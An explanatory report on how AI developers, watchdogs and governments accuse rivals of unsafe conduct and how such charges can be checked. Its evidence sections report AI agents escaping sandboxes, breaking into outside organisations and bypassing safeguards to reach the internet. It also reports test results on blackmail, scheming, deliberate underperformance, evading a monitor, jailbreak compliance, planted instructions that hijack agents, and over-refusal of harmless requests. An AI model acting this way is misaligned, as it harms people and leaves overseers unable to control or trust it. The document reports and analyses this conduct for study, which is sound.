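# How AI developers and governments accuse rivals of unsafe conduct: evidence, disclosure and incentives

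## What an accusation between AI developers is, and how little rivals can see

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and in 2026 their chief executives argued in public about how safe that competition was. Governments also accuse developers in other countries of unsafe conduct.

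An accusation between AI developers is one developer's claim to a third party that a named rival acted unsafely or broke a safety duty. The duty may come from a law or from the rival's own promises. Developers set out most of those promises in safety frameworks, which are published rules that specify the safeguards required for particular capabilities or risks. The third party may be an official, an industry body, a journalist or the public. If the developer raises the matter only with the rival, it is a concern rather than an accusation, and the rival can answer or fix the problem before anyone else hears of it.

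Because an accusation must name its target, much of what executives say about each other does not count. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised people so nervous about AI that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE took as a veiled reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A month later, according to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, Altman complained about firms that promise to behave responsibly only if other companies do. Listeners can guess whom he meant, but he named nobody and described no particular act, so there is nothing for a rival to rebut or an outsider to check.

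### Similar claims from other quarters

Rivals are only one source of safety claims, and the others differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

An employee who blows the whistle has seen things that no competitor has. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity within the decade. As the press reported it, his warning was more about the technology as a whole than any one breach by Anthropic, so it only loosely counts as whistleblowing. But unlike Altman, he had worked inside the company.

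A campaign group works from roughly the same public material as a rival but sells no competing product. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) explained that this could be a legal matter because a California law, SB 53, had since January required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

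Regulators can sue, which gives them a way to obtain internal records that a competitor normally lacks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to TheWrap, the suit's main allegation is that OpenAI failed to contain experimental AI systems, which OpenAI disputes. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to keep its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from escaping test environments. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) links to a report in which he counts at least 80 incidents.

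Developers also report their own safety incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing it or escaped its limits. Much of what outsiders know about a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026 comes from OpenAI's incident report, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described. A self-report usually rests on the best evidence available, but the company chooses what to include. It is not an accusation, though a rival may later use it to make one.

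### Four routes for a concern

A developer that suspects a rival can take the matter to four places, and it can try them in sequence.

- The rival itself. This does the least damage if the suspicion is wrong. It also leaves the rival free to do nothing.
- A shared industry body. The Frontier Model Forum, through which member developers exchange safety and security information, is the existing example. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, which would give such a body more to compare conduct against.
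- A regulator. The same OpenAI statement asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. How useful this route is depends on whether a law covers the conduct and whether the office has staff who can judge it.
- The public, through the press, a blog post or an interview. It is fast and hard to take back.

### What a competitor can and cannot observe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer at the New York Times' DealBook Summit asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered, according to TheWrap. He blamed a race in the "fog of war" and called for shared standards and more transparency between competitors.

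This is not an accusation. Altman was discussing a named rival before a large audience, but he did not claim that it had done anything unsafe, and he expressed the same doubt about his own company. A listener might still become suspicious of Anthropic. His answer is mostly right about what he could know, though it slightly understates it.

A competitor can see a fair amount. Like any customer, it can use a rival's released models, and it can probe them for dangerous answers. It can also read the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also publish longer risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these reports often embarrassing for the companies, which counts in the reports' favour as evidence. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for such reports that developers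 could not game.

Rivals also learn about each other through hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. But rivals mostly learn about a company's reputation this way, and a company can keep its reputation for a practice long after the practice has lapsed.

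A released model reveals less to a rival than it might seem to, because customers get the finished product with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI says it gave outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions with and without those safeguards. It also says it let several other organisations read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. With that access, they could look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, which a rival with an ordinary account generally cannot do.

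Late in 2026 OpenAI offered competitors one more thing to look at, its perplexity figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms, and raises e to that average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

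Lower perplexity scores are better. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

The evidence is clearer about OpenAI's progress over time than about how companies compare. Developers split text into tokens differently, so N, the number of tokens, can differ for the same text. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 500 in the formula's units. If one developer's method yields 250 tokens, the average loss is 2.0 and the perplexity about 7.4. If the other's yields 200, the average is 2.5 and the perplexity about 12.2. The measure also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same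 on OpenAI's own graph, despite being almost three years apart, because most of the gains in between came from later stages of training. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that the test text came from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

Outsiders can see an incident when it affects one of them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, knew it had a problem in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into it. If agents escape without affecting anyone outside the developer, outsiders may never find out unless the developer reports it.

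Rivals cannot see most of what determines whether a developer is careful. They cannot watch a training run, so they do not know when it began, how large it is or whether anyone stopped it after a warning sign. They also do not know how staff use an unreleased model, or whether anyone reads the alerts from the systems that monitor it. Abandoned safeguards are perhaps the hardest to see, because if a team plans one, finds it slow and drops it before launch, the public record may contain no trace of it.

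Even a slowdown is hard to recognise from outside. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A competitor could not tell slower research from a withheld release, because in both cases no new product appears. Companies also report security work that their rivals cannot confirm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, and Amodei says Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Both statements may well be true.

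Even developers do not always know how much harm their own systems have done. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of October 2026, reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations. OpenAI was still going through some 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent, so a rival asked to judge its safety that week would have been guessing.

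### The calls for common limits

By December 2026, the incidents of that summer had pushed the leading companies to ask for rules that would bind all of them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. In early September, Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

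Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He warned against treating the Hugging Face breach as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Altman and Musk endorsed the call to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Later that month, OpenAI paused training again, this time because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

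Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and that Amodei stressed that no security incident had caused the delay. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

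He also asked for a federal law that would require outside testing, public disclosure of serious incidents, and risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a markedly stronger model to help build its successors. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models speed up the making of better AI models. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

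Altman and Brockman answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable AI may become relative to people and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. Reece (2026) wrote in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it should get. OpenAI also repeated Altman's DealBook answer, writing that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

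### Why common limits would bring more accusations

If developers or legislators adopt these proposed limits, accusations of breaking them will probably become more common, even if conduct improves.

A limit makes accusations more specific. A developer that calls a rival reckless today is mostly offering an opinion, but under a 14-day rule it could make the factual claim that the rival used a new model for capability research on day nine. A limit also gives the companies that keep it a reason to complain when others don't. OpenAI argues that shared standards are essential so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and a company that quietly ignores a standard puts the others at that disadvantage. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports Amodei's remark that a six-week delay is very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer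 that waits a year for proof that a rival broke the limit may already have lost the race.

Meanwhile nearly everything the proposals would restrict belongs to the part of a rival's work that competitors cannot watch.

| Proposed limit | What a rival could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before pretraining a new model | The announcement and, much later, a release date | When the run began, and how much smaller research continued |
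| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Usually nothing | Which model staff used for research, and on which day |
| Risk assessment before training or internal use | A summary, if the developer publishes one | Whether the assessment came first and whether anyone acted on it |
| Disclosure of serious incidents | Incidents that outsiders notice | Incidents that stay inside the company |
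| Capability threshold in terms of perplexity | The figure the developer reports | The test text, and scores the developer has not reported |

The waiting period matters most here because it may also be the limit that slows AI development most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would put them off by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland is highly uncertain about the estimates for the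 longer period, and the exact numbers deserve little weight, but it is more plausible that the waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay. If so, a cheat would gain most by breaking the rule that competitors are least able to monitor, and honest companies, knowing this, will suspect each other of breaking it.

Some disputes will involve no cheating. OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Two developers can interpret "sufficient safeguards" differently in good faith, and each can then believe that the other has violated the standards.

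However, a company that has had incidents of its own has reason to hesitate before accusing anyone, and on Amodei's account that includes every company in the industry. Clear rules also help an innocent developer clear its name, provided that someone neutral can investigate. Amodei's evaluators are supposed to do this, but thezvi reports that the companies have so far given them less than the employee-like access they promised. The OpenAI essay names no mechanism for enforcing its limits, as Webtekno observed. Without one, a developer that suspected a breach would have nobody with the power to settle the matter, and going public would look more attractive than it should.

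## Stating the charge: which law, promise or practice was broken

People who call a developer unsafe may mean that it broke a law, its own safety framework, or a pledge it made jointly with other companies. They may also mean that it broke no rule but took too large a risk. Accusers should decide which of these they mean before speaking, because each charge requires different evidence and allows a different defense.

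### Four grounds for calling conduct unsafe

A legal charge needs a provision that was in force at the time and covers both the company and the conduct. The difficulty is usually the conduct, because the new AI laws mostly regulate documents. California's SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer, so if a company does something alarming that its framework doesn't mention, it may not have clearly broken the law. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to add more explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

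Older, more general laws can fill the gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption rather than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state needs no AI-specific rule to argue this, but it does need proof of what happened inside OpenAI, and it complains that OpenAI has handed over very little. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That reply, even if true, doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people.

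To show that a developer broke its own safety framework, an accuser must establish which version applied, that the model crossed one of its thresholds, and that the safeguard required at that threshold was missing. These charges usually fail because the accused developer wrote the rule and also judges whether it applies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework requires and which it only allows, and used their conclusion as the title of their paper: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

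Vague thresholds make this worse. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is by building, without human help, working attacks "of all severity levels" on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had reached it. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough to satisfy the wording.

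Even when a rule sets a precise limit and nobody disputes the result, a developer can still argue that the rule did not apply. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

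The main joint pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The major American companies promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks with risk thresholds, tie specific safeguards to those thresholds, and keep to them. An accuser has to show that the company signed and then broke one of these promises. A missing framework is the easiest breach to prove. xAI had only a draft full of placeholders in February 2025 and published a fuller framework six months after the deadline, by Gallagher's account. For subtler breaches, the accuser mostly has to rely on the company's own framework, with all its loopholes, and no court will enforce the pledge. A rival that also signed does have a better claim to complain, since both companies made the same promise.

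An accuser who can't point to a broken rule has to explain how the conduct could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and what a careful developer would have done instead. Such a charge can be right, but it usually fails because the accused can say that it weighed the same risk and reached a different conclusion.

Two complaints about one Google product show that an accusation is easier to answer and check when it cites a specific rule. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, called the lack of a published safety discussion "rather unacceptable", which gave Google little to respond to. The Midas Project instead cited a sentence in Google's framework that promises evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. It also noted that the new Deep Think scored 84.6%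 on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's spokesperson first replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project now suspects that Deep Think was already running on that newer model. Google's records could show whether it was.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

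In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching both its own framework and, through SB 53, the law.

The clause is in the cybersecurity row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches "High" capability, the row requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The charge therefore had three steps:

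1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. This is common ground, since OpenAI announced it in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).
2. That rating triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards.
3. The safeguards were not in place. OpenAI comes close to conceding this. It writes in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes.

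The clause concerns use inside the company, so strictly the question was what OpenAI's own staff were doing with the model, and on what scale. Press coverage focused instead on the public launch.

OpenAI argued that the rating alone did not trigger the requirement. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to accomplish something like a cyberattack. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

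The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column of risks, but the column of safeguards has no such condition. thezvi and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, both read the passage as unambiguous. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy, and it would be natural to require the safeguard only where the risk exists.

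The critics still seem to have the stronger argument about the wording. A separate row on long-range autonomy already proposes a misalignment report for any autonomous model that is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause would add rather little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post published in April 2025, ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about this model, took High cyber capability to trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, though it added "probably".

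Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it must still show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither point proves that the model could carry out an attack without human direction.

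The answer depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI rated the model High on cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it treated the lack of a demonstrated capability as enough reason not to give that rating. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to put the safeguards in place.

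The charge has had no known outcome. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Johnston said that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about those models, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their abilities are little evidence of what it could do in February.

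### If a rival had brought the same charge

The argument would have been just as good if Anthropic had made it instead of a campaign group, because the framework and the system card are public and anyone can compare them. Anthropic might also have added evidence, since its engineers could have given the released model long tasks and reported how far it got without help.

Readers would have received the complaint differently, though, and wondered whether it was really about safety. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two models compete for the same programmers.

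They would also have looked at Anthropic's own conduct. Something similar happened in reverse when Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 as ad hoc, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about it. thezvi thought the criticism valid. Calvin agreed but asked why it did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's finding on autonomy. Calvin's question doesn't refute Brown's criticism, but it did turn attention to OpenAI.

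A rival that makes an accusation can also be held to its own reading of the rules. If Anthropic had insisted that developers must follow the plain words of their frameworks, whatever they privately intended, others could have held Anthropic to the same standard. That risk would have made the charge more credible, but also less attractive to bring.

### How rewriting a promise removes a ground

That same month, February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before this change, made in version 3.0, Anthropic had committed that if a model reached a given capability, it would put a given safeguard in place or pause.

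Under the old text, a rival that learned Anthropic had trained past a threshold without the required safeguard could have accused it of breaking its word. Under the new text, the rival can say only that going ahead was dangerous, even though the conduct and the danger would be the same, and Anthropic can reply that it judged the risk differently.

Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise were partly competitive. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could mean a ruinous slowdown. A developer may therefore assess its models more honestly if it has promised less. Karnofsky does not believe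 that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why he worries about it. OpenAI concluded that its model lacked a capability that would have required a safeguard OpenAI did not yet have. There is no evidence that convenience swayed OpenAI, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

Critics think this gives up too much. Gallagher argues that if the most safety-conscious company minimises its commitments, the rest will follow. She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Like Anthropic, she thinks the old policy failed because it bound only one company, but they disagree about what should follow from that. She wants minimum standards for every developer, and she is right that until those exist, each rewrite leaves outsiders with less to hold a company to.

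Companies can also move the legal duty into a separate document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. If she is right, violating the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not have violated SB 53, even before version 3.0 of the policy.

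OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it kept its older Preparedness Framework and published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address the law. If someone repeated the February charge about a newer model, OpenAI might therefore reply that they had cited the wrong document.

The Midas Project has since cited the newer document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control, but had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This charge is much easier to check than the February one because readers can search the system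 cards for the tiers. OpenAI's best answer might be that it assigned tiers but kept them private, so the Midas Project needs to show that OpenAI promised to publish them.

Rewriting a safety policy does not excuse a breach of the earlier version, but the accuser has to be able to produce that version. OpenAI was already preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anyone who may need to rely on such a policy should keep a dated copy.

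### The elements of a usable charge

An accusation that someone else can check needs six things.

- The system. Name the model and version. The dispute over Deep Think is largely about which model was running.
- The dates. Give the date of the conduct and the date of the rule, and say whether the conduct was training, internal use or public release.
- The rule. Quote the clause and identify the version. If there is no rule, say so and defend the judgement of risk openly.
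- The facts. Separate what the accuser saw from what it infers.
- The possible harm. Explain what could go wrong because of this particular breach. A late document and an unwatched model are not equally serious.
- What would refute it. Name the evidence that would make the accuser withdraw. This is the element people most often leave out, and it gives an innocent developer a quick way to end the matter.

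Here is an invented example. An executive says of a fictional rival, Northgate: "They're reckless. They rushed their new model into use and nobody is watching it." Northgate can only deny being reckless. The same suspicion could read:

> Section 3.2 of Northgate's safety framework, version 4, in force since 2 March, requires live monitoring whenever more than 100 staff use a model rated High for cybersecurity. In its system card of 9 June, Northgate rated its N-2 model High and wrote that it reviews the model's activity the next day. On 12 June it wrote on its blog that 600 engineers were using N-2. We infer that Northgate was breaching section 3.2 on 12 June. If N-2 tried to disable a safeguard, staff might not find out until the next day. We know of no case in which this happened. We will withdraw this claim if Northgate shows that live monitoring was running by 12 June, or that the 600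 engineers were using an older model with a lower rating.

This version of the charge is less exciting and much more modest. It leaves out any accusation of recklessness and includes the admission that no harm is known. But Northgate could refute it in an afternoon with one monitoring log, and if Northgate declined to, a regulator would know which log to ask for.

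## Collecting evidence about a rival

The invented charge against Northgate was unusually easy to support because Northgate had published every fact in it. Most suspicions concern things a rival has not published, so an accuser needs other kinds of evidence. The table lists them roughly in order of how easily a stranger could check them.

| Source | What it can prove | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
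| Published documents | What the rival promised and what it admits | Whether staff did what the document describes |
| Tests of a released model | How the model answered particular requests on a particular day | What the rival knew before release, or how it treats unreleased models |
| Victims' logs | That an intruder got in, when, and what it did there | Why it happened and, sometimes, who was responsible |
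| The accuser's own logs | How accounts linked to the rival used the accuser's service | What the rival did on its own computers |
| Statements by present or former staff | What one person saw inside the company | Whether it was typical, or still goes on |
| Government intelligence | Private plans and messages that nobody else could obtain | Often very little to outsiders, because publishing it would expose the source |

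The sources that reveal the most about conduct inside a company tend to be the hardest for outsiders to verify. An employee may know that a team dropped a safeguard before launch, but outsiders have only the employee's word for it. Combining sources helps because an insider can point investigators to a document or test that could confirm the claim.

Published documents are most useful when they contain admissions. For example, OpenAI made a concession about its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex that no outside test could have established. Victims' logs may not show what an AI agent was trying to do. After the Hugging Face breach, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed OpenAI's records to work this out.

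An accuser's own logs offer limited support for a charge of unsafe conduct. They can support a charge of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission, but that charge is mainly about copying. The accuser also holds the only copy of the logs and can choose which parts to show.

### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

Testing a released model is the one method that a rival can start on its own. In the best-documented case, from the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) published an account of its tests on the same day.

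Both companies ran their tests through the public API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each relaxed some safety filters outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models better than products such as ChatGPT, which add their own filters and instructions.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude, acting as the auditor, invented scenarios from 250 short instructions, played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, which usually didn't identify the model being tested. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

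GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 performed worst on misuse. When the scenario's instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make methamphetamine and shop for nuclear material, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, but it also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

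Anthropic also published a result that reflected badly on itself. In a test where a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to general ability and to a test setup that handicapped OpenAI's models.

Claude's results in OpenAI's tests were also mixed. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched o3's perfect score on one test of protecting a secret password. On factual questions, with web browsing switched off, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions and got more wrong. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would scheme, for example by lying about their work or deliberately underperforming, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

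Both companies warned readers, with good reason, against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools around Claude and made every model write its tool commands as plain text, which was not the usual format for OpenAI's models. This almost certainly caused the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had changed the scenario to make it work for those two models, so neither figure is comparable with Claude's.

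OpenAI's jailbreaking test shows how easily grading errors could lead to a false accusation. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, and its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often failed to recognise a polite or indirect refusal. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding his discrimination against disabled tenants. Opus 4 instead gave lawful advice on screening applicants, and the grader marked that as a failure. A company that wanted to accuse a rival could have used the first scores without reading the answers. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also advises evaluators to read transcripts, though its aim is to catch models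 that cheat on a test.

Tests can also make a rival's model look safer than it is. OpenAI had designed most of its scheming scenarios to catch scheming in its own smaller models, and those scenarios may miss another model's weaknesses. A good score for Claude on them is therefore weak evidence that Claude schemes less.

The two companies exchanged results before publishing so that each could correct misunderstandings about how to use its models. A company preparing an accusation in secret can't get this correction. It also has to work quickly, because evidence about a model goes out of date. For example, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the two reports appeared.

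Later research has been less reciprocal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, but nobody from a competing frontier developer.

### Two claims about DeepSeek

In an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025 (Schneider 2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to see whether they would produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

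This is a serious accusation by a competitor, but Amodei gave no figures for the number of questions, the refusal rate or the other models' scores. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the questions themselves private, since a list of effective bioweapons questions could help people trying to build such weapons, but it could have safely published the number of questions and the refusal rates.

In written answers to a House committee, published after a June hearing, Anthropic apparently returned to the subject, saying that DeepSeek's R1 model "rarely refused" questions relevant to dangerous national security issues (U.S. Congress, 2025). This claim is slightly weaker than "no blocks whatsoever", but it still doesn't give a refusal rate. Some Chinese readers had dismissed the original remark as commercial or national rivalry. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and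 a Procurement IP Manifesto* quotes one who warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". A refusal rate might not have changed that reader's mind, but other people could have tried to reproduce it, because DeepSeek had released R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

CAISI published a much fuller charge on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* names the three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and the four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Its main safety findings concern R1-0528, which it judged the most secure of the three:

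- With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to derail them. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

These results make Amodei's remark more believable but don't confirm it. CAISI's headline figure is for a later version of R1, tested with a jailbreak on malicious requests in general. Amodei was talking about bioweapons and a model that needed no jailbreak.

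CAISI's evaluation also has weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services. This is plausible for DeepSeek but can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose developers keep the weights private. The test is fair for a business that downloads DeepSeek's model, but it may exaggerate the danger for someone using DeepSeek's own app, because it leaves out any filters the company adds. CAISI may also have compared a Chinese model without added protections to American models with their usual ones.

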